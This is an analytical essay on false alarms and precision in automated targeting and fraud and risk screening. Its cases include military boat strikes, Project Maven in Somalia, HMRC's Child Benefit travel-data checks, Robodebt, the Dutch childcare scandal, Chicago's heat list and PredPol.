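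If the military chose its targets as well as the Coast Guard did in 2024 and 2025, between 8 and 14 of the 74 strikes hit boats with no drugs aboard. The lower number excludes boats whose crews had broken some other law. Experts told Putterman that the comparison might not hold, because the military may have had better intelligence about the boats it attacked. If so, the government could show it by publishing the intelligence for a sample of past strikes. Some crews may also have thrown drugs overboard before the Coast Guard stopped them, in which case the Coast Guard's precision was higher than the letter suggests.

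When the Coast Guard boards and searches a boat, the search is a second test that uses new evidence, and it clears innocent crews after a delay. The Coast Guard used no lethal force against any of the 212 boats, although it fired warning or disabling shots or used other non-lethal force 105 times. Between September and November 2025, the military destroyed 22 boats and killed 83 people, while the Coast Guard intercepted 38 boats, according to New York Times reporting quoted in *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2026). Because interception works this well, the military should require much stronger evidence to destroy a boat than to intercept one, but it has not shown that it does.

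The same reporting raises doubts about how bad the government considers a miss. The government sent home most of the people the Coast Guard captured, because prosecutors had orders to stop charging most low-level smugglers. An agent pointed out that the government was killing people as "so dangerous and so horrible" and deporting others like them as "so minor". President Trump describes the campaign as an armed conflict with drug cartels. On that view the crews are enemies whom the government need not capture, but this does not easily explain why it frees the ones the Coast Guard catches.

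### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept investigated whether civilian deaths had changed when the US military began using AI in its targeting. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme. The analysis compares Airwars' records of suspected US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after that date. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the Intercept's version.

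| | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, but there were only about 9 such strikes before Maven and 31 after it, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

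Maven was also one of several changes. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to the former arms investigator Brian Castner on Democracy Now!, US forces there had followed a "near-certainty standard" until then. The Intercept lists other changes, including allowing officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. Looser rules would probably increase both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each, with or without AI.

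The timing supports this explanation. Purkiss (2018) reported that Trump ordered at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in his first year in office, more than three times as many as in the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year, so the rise in strikes had begun before the software arrived.

It also gives the analysis a poor baseline. Its two years before Maven include about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones. A fairer test would compare those nine months to a similar period after Maven's introduction. This would leave very few strikes, but it would at least separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules.

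The counts are uncertain because several forces bomb targets in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, although a stricter approach would risk overlooking covert American ones. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat found 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017 and described only 14 as US-supported. Airwars' count of 64 strikes covers nearly the same period, so the two organisations must have used very different criteria.

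*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, which is more careful than the headline. They don't show that Maven increased the harm, and the Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed. Palantir, which supplies the system that displays Maven's results, says its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures don't support that claim either.

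Maven could have contributed without making any mistakes. It helps analysts find more possible targets in less time, so if commanders attack a constant share of them, the number of strikes rises. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an object that Maven detects correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and his friends were farm workers driving home from an olive press. Two of them died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to assume that it contained fighters.

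Outsiders cannot isolate the software's effect unless they know which strikes used it, and the military may not know either. In February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said Maven had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters asked about his death for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described.

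The public record of US strikes in Somalia has become less complete since 2025, when Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments. US forces carried out at least 104 strikes there in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

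## What happened when fraud detectors cut off people's payments?

Benefits agencies can learn more about their false alarms than armies can, because people whose payments stop usually ask for the money. The best-documented recent case is a crackdown by the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), on parents who kept claiming Child Benefit after moving abroad. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated it in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

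### Flight records as evidence of emigration

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. With some exceptions, claimants have to live in the UK. Most don't have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so HMRC can keep paying a family for years after it emigrates.

The Home Office looked for such families by comparing a list of claimants with airline passenger details. It sent HMRC the names of those who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. The records showed who intended to fly, so a parent who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left. They also covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and returned by ferry could appear to still be abroad. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data did not prove where anyone lived.

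HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,262 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff looked in payroll tax records for signs that the matched claimants still had jobs in the UK. This employment check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible. The share falls to 54% if the people cleared by the employment check are also counted as false alarms.

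The arithmetic of base rates would predict these results. The pilot found 2,245 ineligible claimants, so at least 1.1% of the sample should not have been paid. The travel records wrongly flagged another 1,938 people, or about 1% of everyone else. Because the base rate and the false-alarm rate were about equal, roughly half of the matches were right. The employment check cut the false-alarm rate to 0.7%.

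### From pilot to rollout

HMRC began the full rollout in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. Managers thought the employment check was too complicated for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process, so HMRC suspended payments before doing the check.

The travel data also changed. In the pilot, the Home Office looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before.

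Until mid-September HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week, about 2,000 in all. It then sped up, and in one week of October it opened 5,240. HMRC began deciding cases in October, according to its chief executive's letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). It therefore sped up before it had decided any of the first 2,000 cases, whose outcomes could have warned it that something was wrong. By the time it stopped at the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 families.

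The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes the case of Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire whose family lost its payments. HMRC wrote to her that she had moved to Spain. She had never been there and had no passport, so she thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until the money failed to arrive. Another mother lost her payments because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate and the family never boarded. Parents whose supposed destination was in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

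The method worked worst in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross the land border, where no passenger records are made. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 were eligible, so precision was 10%, compared with 39% for the whole exercise.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the pilot had included too few people from Northern Ireland, probably about 140, to reveal the problem. That should have been enough, because about 75 of the 140 would have been ineligible at the pilot's overall rate, but only 14 at the rate later seen in Northern Ireland. Anyone who broke down the results by region would have noticed the difference, unless the employment check had already cleared most of the eligible people.

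### How many families lost their payments wrongly?

Officials and auditors have published several answers, which differ mainly in whom they count.

| Source | Eligible families | Share of those suspended | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, January 2026 | 17,048 | 71% | An interim count that mistakenly included cases HMRC had assessed but never opened |
| Auditors' press notice, June 2026 | "over 8000" | 37% | Only families who proved their eligibility during an enquiry |
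| Auditors' full report, June 2026 | 14,156 | 59% | Those families and the ones cleared by a late employment check |
| HMRC, September 2026 | about 14,400 | 61% | The same two groups, after more decisions and appeals |

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises a March 2026 letter in which HMRC explained its mistake. According to Marks's corrected figures, HMRC had confirmed about 12,800 families as eligible by the end of December, about 4,200 fewer than it had told the committee.

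The National Audit Office press notice, by contrast, gives too low a figure. Its "over 8000" appears to be the 8,829 families who proved their eligibility themselves. It leaves out 5,327 more whom HMRC cleared when it brought back a simpler employment check that autumn. Those families had lost their payments too, so the best figure is the latest one, about 14,400.

Early estimates of the share of ineligible claimants were also too low. By the end of December HMRC had confirmed only about 1,000, and news reports said that about 4% of the suspended families had been claiming wrongly. But most eligible parents had contacted HMRC quickly, while people who had left the country often didn't reply, and their cases took longer to close. Among closed cases, the ineligible share was 8% in December, 41% in February and 39% in July. To estimate precision fairly, an agency has to follow every case in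 a sample until it closes, because the first cases to close may differ greatly from the rest.

Even the 39% is uncertain. HMRC ends payments to people who don't respond, and some of them may live in the UK and have missed the letters. About 300 families had asked for a reconsideration by the end of April, and the number of ineligible claimants has fallen by about 300 since February. HMRC may also have cleared some emigrants, because from late October it let people confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. Ineligible claimants are also not necessarily dishonest. Most wrong payments of Child Benefit go to people who failed to report a change in their circumstances, and some of them forgot.

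### Why was the rollout less accurate than the pilot?

The auditors compared the two stages by counting everyone whom HMRC investigated, including those cleared by an employment check.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by an employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Proved eligible in an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
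| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing employment check, which critics concentrated on, explains only part of the damage. If HMRC had run the check first, it would have spared those 5,327 families, and about 49% of the people it still suspended would have been ineligible. That is higher than the 38% without the check but well below the pilot's 61%.

The longer search window probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. It brought in old absences, including some from before the child in the claim was born. HMRC blames the phone confirmations, and the auditors agreed that these probably lowered the standard of proof. If HMRC is right, the detector was no worse than in the pilot, and people who would have failed the pilot's stricter test were passing an easier one. The auditors did not separate the two effects.

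### The £60 million and the families

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. This is about £6,500 for each ineligible claimant, or nearly three years of payments for two children, so the estimate presumably includes future payments that HMRC would otherwise have made.

HMRC repaid eligible families what it had withheld, so their main losses were the weeks without the money and the effort and worry of getting it back. By the end of December, it had completed 93% of its enquiries into families it found eligible, but about 1,000 were still waiting into the new year. It couldn't tell the auditors how long payments took to resume on average. It handled more than 22,500 calls and paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. That total is only weak evidence that the harm was small, because people had to show that they had suffered a loss or distress to get compensation, and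 many may not have tried.

If the only alternative was to do nothing, the exercise was probably worthwhile. £60 million divided by 14,400 is about £4,200, and few families can have suffered that much harm from a temporary suspension. But HMRC could have asked for evidence first and stopped payments only to those who didn't provide it.

Waiting a month would have meant paying each ineligible claimant about £117 more for one child, or £195 for two. For 9,300 claimants, that comes to between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, at most 3% of the savings. Immediate suspension saved only this extra money, and it also stopped payments to 14,400 eligible families. It was justified only if losing the payments without warning harmed each of those families by less than about £75 to £125. At the pilot's precision of 61%, the limit would have been about £180 to £305, so the case for suspending first was weak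 even before HMRC dropped the check.

According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an internal HMRC report gave another reason for suspending payments first: it would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". Tina Pearson's case supports this, since she responded only when her money stopped. But HMRC could have waited another month before stopping it, and by then many other parents would have answered the letter.

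According to the same report, from mid-November 2025, HMRC still expected about 64% of cases to prove ineligible. That was the pilot's forecast, which HMRC kept for months after it stopped using the pilot's method. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee to expect between 30% and 50%.

### Risk appetite and governance

The auditors criticised HMRC for never properly considering its risk appetite, the amount of harm it would accept in pursuit of its aims. Here that would have meant deciding how many eligible families it was willing to cut off for each ineligible one it found. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise. Operational, analytical and policy staff agreed to move the employment check at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing what might go wrong.

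A board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury had recommended the rollout based on the pilot's results. The board reviews whether departments may lawfully share data to fight fraud, and leaves what they do with the data to them. The pilot included an employment check, but HMRC deployed the detector without it. HMRC did not tell the board about the planned change, and the rules did not require it to. The board says it would expect to hear of such a change, and it now asks departments once a year whether they have made any.

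HMRC had assessed the likely effect on eligible claimants in advance, and expected to involve fewer than 1% of all recipients and cause them a "small additional administrational burden". But 1% of 6.9 million families is 69,000. The percentage is also a share of everyone screened rather than of those flagged, like the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate.

The auditors recommended that HMRC state how much risk it will accept, though they did not propose a figure. They also recommended that it measure claimants' experience as well as money saved, and reassess any project it can't staff as planned. They urged HMRC not to give up on new methods. The chair of the Treasury Committee had been harsher the previous November, when she called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

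### Asking first

HMRC started again in March 2026 and now runs the employment check before it contacts anyone. Claimants then have a month to send evidence while their payments continue. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the absence.

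It also began slowly, with 50 new cases a week, rising to 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked how every case was handled. The pace must have risen sharply later, because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July, more than twice as many as those weekly numbers would produce.

Almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed by then were ineligible, close to the 49% that the first rollout would have achieved with the employment check. The share may well rise, since the early decisions in the first rollout mostly concerned eligible people. At a similar stage in October 2025, only 19% of closed cases were ineligible. More importantly, a false alarm now usually means some paperwork for a family, because those who answer the first letter in time keep their payments while HMRC looks at the evidence.

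HMRC had forecast savings of about £350 million over five years, but Marks now expects less because of the slower start. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering looking further back in the travel records again, this time with safeguards against flagging absences that predate the claim. A savings forecast can act like a throughput goal, and this one is already leading HMRC back towards a change that probably made the first rollout less accurate. The safeguards could prevent a repeat, and HMRC could check by testing the longer window on a small sample first.

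### The case for screening claimants

HMRC overpaid an estimated £270 million in Child Benefit in 2025–26, about 2% of what it spent on the benefit. These overpayments were one of two reasons the auditor general again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts (National Audit Office, *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26*, 2026). A parliamentary committee estimated that fraud and error cost between £55 billion and £81 billion a year across government (O'Donnell, *Fraud costing taxpayers up to £81BILLION a year*, 2026).

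An agency that wants to reduce these losses has to choose whom to investigate, and a detector can help it choose better than the alternatives. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit checks and about 40% for its checks on tax credits, an older benefit. If about 2% of claims are wrong, as the share of overspending suggests, random checks would disturb about 49 eligible families for each ineligible one found. HMRC's main alternative was to ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility regularly. Early detection can also help ineligible claimants, since a parent who forgot to report a move will owe less after one year than after ten.

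This argument depends on the hit rate staying high outside the pilot. The first rollout had a hit rate of 38%, which was worse than HMRC's ordinary checks. Amsterdam dropped a model for screening welfare applicants after a disappointing trial. A good average can also conceal unequal treatment, as researchers found in US tax audits. But the pilot shows that travel records are useful for deciding whom to ask.

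### Social Security's search for phone fraud

HMRC was right that a substantial number of claimants had emigrated. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, looked for a type of fraud far rarer than officials believed.

In April 2025 the agency began to screen benefit claims made by phone. The next month, the news site Nextgov/FCW obtained an internal document with the results. The agency had checked some 110,000 claims, flagged fewer than 1% of them, and judged two to be probably fraudulent. Meanwhile, it was processing retirement claims 25% more slowly.

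The check followed weeks of alarm about phone fraud. In March, a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, said on television that 40% of calls to the agency came from fraudsters. The agency's statistic was that about 40% of direct-deposit fraud, in which a thief diverts someone's benefits to another bank account, involved a phone call to change the account details. He had confused the share of frauds that involve a call with the share of calls that involve fraud.

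The share of frauds that involve a phone call can be far higher than the share of calls that come from thieves. Suppose thieves divert 1,000 people's payments a year, 400 of them by phone, and the agency answers 10 million calls. Then 40% of the frauds involve a call, but only 1 call in 25,000 comes from a thief. The statistic also concerned changes to bank details, so it didn't show how many new claims were false.

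The check found two probable frauds among 110,000 claims, which suggests a base rate of about 1 in 55,000. It may have missed some frauds and deterred others, but even if it missed 99 of every 100, fraud would have affected only about 0.2% of claims. If 40% of the claims had been fraudulent, there would have been 44,000 frauds to find, and delaying everyone might have been justified. The agency could have learned from a few thousand claims that fraud was rare before it slowed down the rest.

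### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In three older scandals, fraud detectors did more harm because of how agencies acted on their flags. In one of them, Michigan used a computer system to find people guilty of fraud automatically.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records conflicted. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If someone didn't reply in time, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

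The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, about 34,000 (85%) were wrong. Officials had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Officials may have handled clearer cases, so the lower error rate doesn't prove that their involvement prevented mistakes.

As with any data match, a conflict between two records did not prove fraud, and a claimant's failure to reply was little further evidence if the claimant never saw the question. Michigan refunded about $21 million, and in 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement with people whose money the state had seized.

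### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a faulty calculation to estimate people's incomes. The benefits agency had long compared the incomes people reported every two weeks with the annual incomes in their tax records. When the figures didn't match, officials would normally ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the government instead divided a person's annual income evenly across the year and assumed they had earned the average amount each fortnight, unless the person proved otherwise.

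Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 during the months when she earned nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have one.

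The comparison was a defensible way to choose which records to examine more closely, but it produced many errors when the government used it as proof of a debt. Automation let the government send as many as 20,000 notices a week, about as many as officials had previously handled in a year. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

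In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay an additional A$112 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

### Risk scores and total repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show them why an application had scored highly.

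After a review, the authority demanded the whole allowance back if parents could not account for even a small part of the costs. A family that had received €12,000 and lacked receipts for €500 could owe all €12,000. Officials could also label parents culpable and refuse them an affordable repayment plan. Some parents lost their homes.

Under such a rule, even a correct flag could do far more harm than the error it uncovered. A model that was quite good at finding incomplete paperwork would still have sent thousands of honest families into debt. Investigators also treated all the customers of certain childcare agencies as suspects, so even a perfect model would not have prevented the scandal. A proportionate recovery rule would have prevented much of the harm, even with a bad model.

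The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. It had expected to compensate roughly 26,000 parents. By 2025, about 69,000 had applied, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

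## What have police lists of high-risk people achieved?

Police forces also score people to try to prevent violence. The software draws on records of arrests, victims and known contacts. People with the highest scores may get a visit from an officer, closer surveillance or an offer of help such as job training.

Chicago's police began using such scores in 2012. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the city's South Side, and warned him not to commit further crimes. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) reports that McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on what became known as the "heat list".

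### Chicago's first list

The first version of the list, officially the Strategic Subjects List, scored people only on their links to homicide victims. A person had a link if the police had once arrested them together with someone who later died in a homicide. A link through one other person also counted. Scores rose with the number of links over five years, and recent links counted for more. The model was therefore predicting who would be killed, although the police also treated the people on the list as possible killers.

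Each police district was to get a list of its 20 highest-scoring residents, plus anyone else with the maximum score. Headquarters staff then changed some of the names based on their own intelligence. The final list, issued in March 2013, had 426 people. District commanders got almost no guidance on how to use it, and most simply told officers to visit the people listed or make contact when they saw them.

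The research organisation RAND evaluated the results in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). Because of the staff's changes, some people with high scores had stayed off the list, so the researchers could form a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, links and other respects. They then followed both groups for a year.

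People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from a 63% lower risk of being shot to a 75% higher one. Monthly homicides in the city fell by about four after the list came out, but the fall had begun months earlier.

The only clear difference was that the police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting as people in the matched group. This estimate is based on nine arrests of people on the list and five in the matched group, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.2 to 6.7. The police told the evaluators that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. That may have helped them solve cases, but it also means they were using a list of likely victims to find suspects.

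Only 3 of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on the list. Its precision and detection rate were both 0.7%. Saunders and colleagues put the risk for people on the list at 233 times that of the average resident, but they compared them with residents who had no criminal record. Compared with the whole city, the risk was about 47 times as high.

### From 426 names to 399,412

Later versions gave a score to everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores, a number equal to about 15% of the city's population, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Someone arrested for speeding could get a score, while a gunshot victim whom the police had never arrested could not. The model counted arrests even if prosecutors had dropped the charges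 or a court had acquitted the person.

A score did not by itself lead to any action, but every officer could look it up. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Commanders could use the scores when choosing people for a programme of tougher prosecution. People officially warned because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even though the warnings were supposed to connect them with social services.

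Few users understood the scores. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people who had one were gang members or associates, but only 16% were listed as gang members in police records. The scores were also out of date. Nobody recalculated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble during that time kept his old score.

By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version of the list, the police were already using the fifth. Neither RAND nor the police ever evaluated versions two to five. The department shut the programme down in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

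### Predicting who will be shot

Violence may still be predictable even though the first list failed. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a model on 20 years of Chicago police records, with 1,411 measures for each person (*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, 2022). They used it to rank 327,181 people by their risk of being shot in the 18 months from April 2018, a period the training data did not cover.

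Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 were shot, a precision of 16.6% and 106 times the city's average rate. Precision remained fairly high when the list was longer. Among the top 4,244 people, 11.5% were shot, including about 11% of the 3,744 people ranked below the first 500.

These results are hard to compare with those of the police lists because the definitions of a true case differ:

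| People flagged | What counts as a true case | Period | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 426 on the first police list | Killed | 12 months | 0.7% |
| 426 on the first police list | Victim of a shooting or arrested for one | 12 months | 6.8% |
| Top 400 on a later police list, according to its developers | Involved in gun violence | 18 months | 29% |
| Top 500 in the Heller study | Shot | 18 months | 16.6% |

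The developers' 29% looks best, but it covers anyone involved in gun violence, including offenders. Police usually learn who fired a gun only if they solve the case, and in the early 2010s they made an arrest in fewer than 10% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings. If they search for suspects on the list, they will also find more offenders there. Heller and colleagues chose to predict victims because nearly all of them go to hospital, and hospitals in Illinois must report gunshot wounds. Police are therefore no more likely to record that someone has been shot if they were already watching him closely.

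This choice also limited racial bias. Black men appear in police records more often than others, partly because of how officers behave, which could have led the model to exaggerate their risk. But on average, its predictions for Black residents matched the rate at which they were shot. The model could still rank individuals wrongly, and it made no prediction for a third of the city's shooting victims because they had too little recent contact with the police. The top 4,244 included almost no women.

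### An offer of help and a police stop

The top 500 included about five false alarms for each correct flag. Offering all 500 people a place on a programme that halves their risk would prevent about 42 shootings, or one for every 12 places. Heller and colleagues estimate that such a programme would be worth up to $190,900 per person. The 417 people who would not have been shot even without the programme would need the help less, and they could turn it down.

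If the police stopped and searched everyone on the same list, they would stop 417 people who were not going to be shot and 83 who were. Stopping a future victim does little to protect him. To justify the stops, the police would need to know how many of the 500 were about to commit a crime, which the model was not designed to predict. Some victims of gun violence are also offenders, but these results don't show how many. A forecast may also not meet the level of suspicion the law requires for a stop.

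A visit from an officer who brings a leaflet about job training can be an offer of help or a threat, and people who received Chicago's official warnings could not know which it was. A programme called READI Chicago separated help from policing more clearly. It used a model closely related to Heller's to find men at high risk and gave community organisations publicly available information about them. The organisations invited the men to take part, and the programme shared no information with the police.

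Outreach workers also referred men they knew, and these men responded better to the programme than those the model had found. But serious violence fell only among the outreach workers' referrals whom the model also rated as high-risk. The score seems to have been most useful when combined with the outreach workers' knowledge.

### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used software to help identify "prolific offenders", people it thought likely to commit more crimes, and used the list mainly to put pressure on them. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the scoring system counted arrests even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and gave people points for being suspects. According to *VICTORY*, a podcast by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, the list came to include hundreds of people, many of them minors.

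Florida sheriff's deputies repeatedly visited the homes of people on the list, sometimes in the middle of the night. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students* describes tickets for missing mailbox numbers and overgrown grass, and quotes a former deputy who summarized the orders as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." The Institute for Justice (2025) recounts that one deputy boasted in a performance review of giving a mother so many citations that she lost her home.

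Three of the four residents who sued were parents of children on the list. The software had not flagged the parents themselves, so a count of false alarms would have left them out. Fining a teenager's mother for long grass also does not stop the teenager from stealing cars, so a more accurate list would not have helped much.

The sheriff's office said in 2022 that the programme had reduced crime and connected offenders with resources, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). A fall in crime is weak evidence without a comparison, as the falling homicides in Chicago showed. In 2023 the office told the court that it was phasing out the list.

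The case ended in December 2024 with a payment of $105,000 and a promise not to resume the programme. According to the settlement, which the Institute for Justice (2024) published, deputies went beyond the ordinary right to knock on someone's door and interfered with family life, but the sheriff still denies liability. The residents' lawyers went further than that when they announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution. The court had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and had left the question of how deputies applied them to these families for trial.

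### Predicting places

Other police software predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will be involved. A false alarm may lead to nothing worse than a needless drive past a row of shops, but it is more serious if officers treat whoever they find there as a suspect.

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought a product of this kind from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a police shift and a square about 500 feet wide. The police say they hardly ever used the predictions to direct patrols. This made the town a good place to test them, because patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared ten months of predictions from 2018 with crime reports.

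| | Predictions without a patrol | Correct predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 32 (0.6%) | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | about 0.1% | 116 | 8 |

Across all types of crime, fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions (under 0.5%) were right. But the software made 80 predictions a day in a town that reported about one such crime a day. Even if it had predicted every crime once, its precision would have been only about 1.4%. Much of the failure therefore came from the number of predictions, which worked like a quota set far above the number of crimes. Many victims don't report crimes, so the true precision was probably somewhat higher.

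An earlier field trial was more favourable. Mohler and colleagues (2015), some of whom had developed the software, found that its method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a police analyst did, and that patrols using it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. The two results are compatible because police have to patrol somewhere, so a forecast that is usually wrong can still be useful if it is better than their current method. However, The Markup judged the Plainfield predictions only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023.

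### How a feedback loop works

Predictions can also change the records the software learns from. Suppose officers patrol a neighbourhood and find people using drugs, an offence nobody would have reported. The software treats the new records as evidence of more crime and raises the neighbourhood's score, which leads to more patrols and more records. The same can happen to a person. Officers who watch someone closely are more likely to record a contact or make an arrest, which may raise that person's score and lead to more surveillance.

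Lum and Isaac simulated this process in Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, poor areas as elsewhere. PredPol's published algorithm, run on the police's drug records, would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted that crime was increasingly concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

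According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it excluded drug crime from its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The simulation therefore shows what the algorithm could do with drug-crime records, not what it did in Oakland.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics for two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day an officer goes to one of them, with a probability equal to its share of past records. If only the officer's own discoveries enter the records, then

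chance that the next record comes from A = (A's records × A's crime rate) ÷ [(A's records × A's crime rate) + (B's records × B's crime rate)]

Past crime records from area A make future patrols there more likely, even though those records partly reflect where the officer went before. If areas A and B have equal crime rates, the split of patrols between them settles at a level that depends on the original records and on luck, so it may not be even. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B, although a fair split, proportional to those rates, would give B about 52%.

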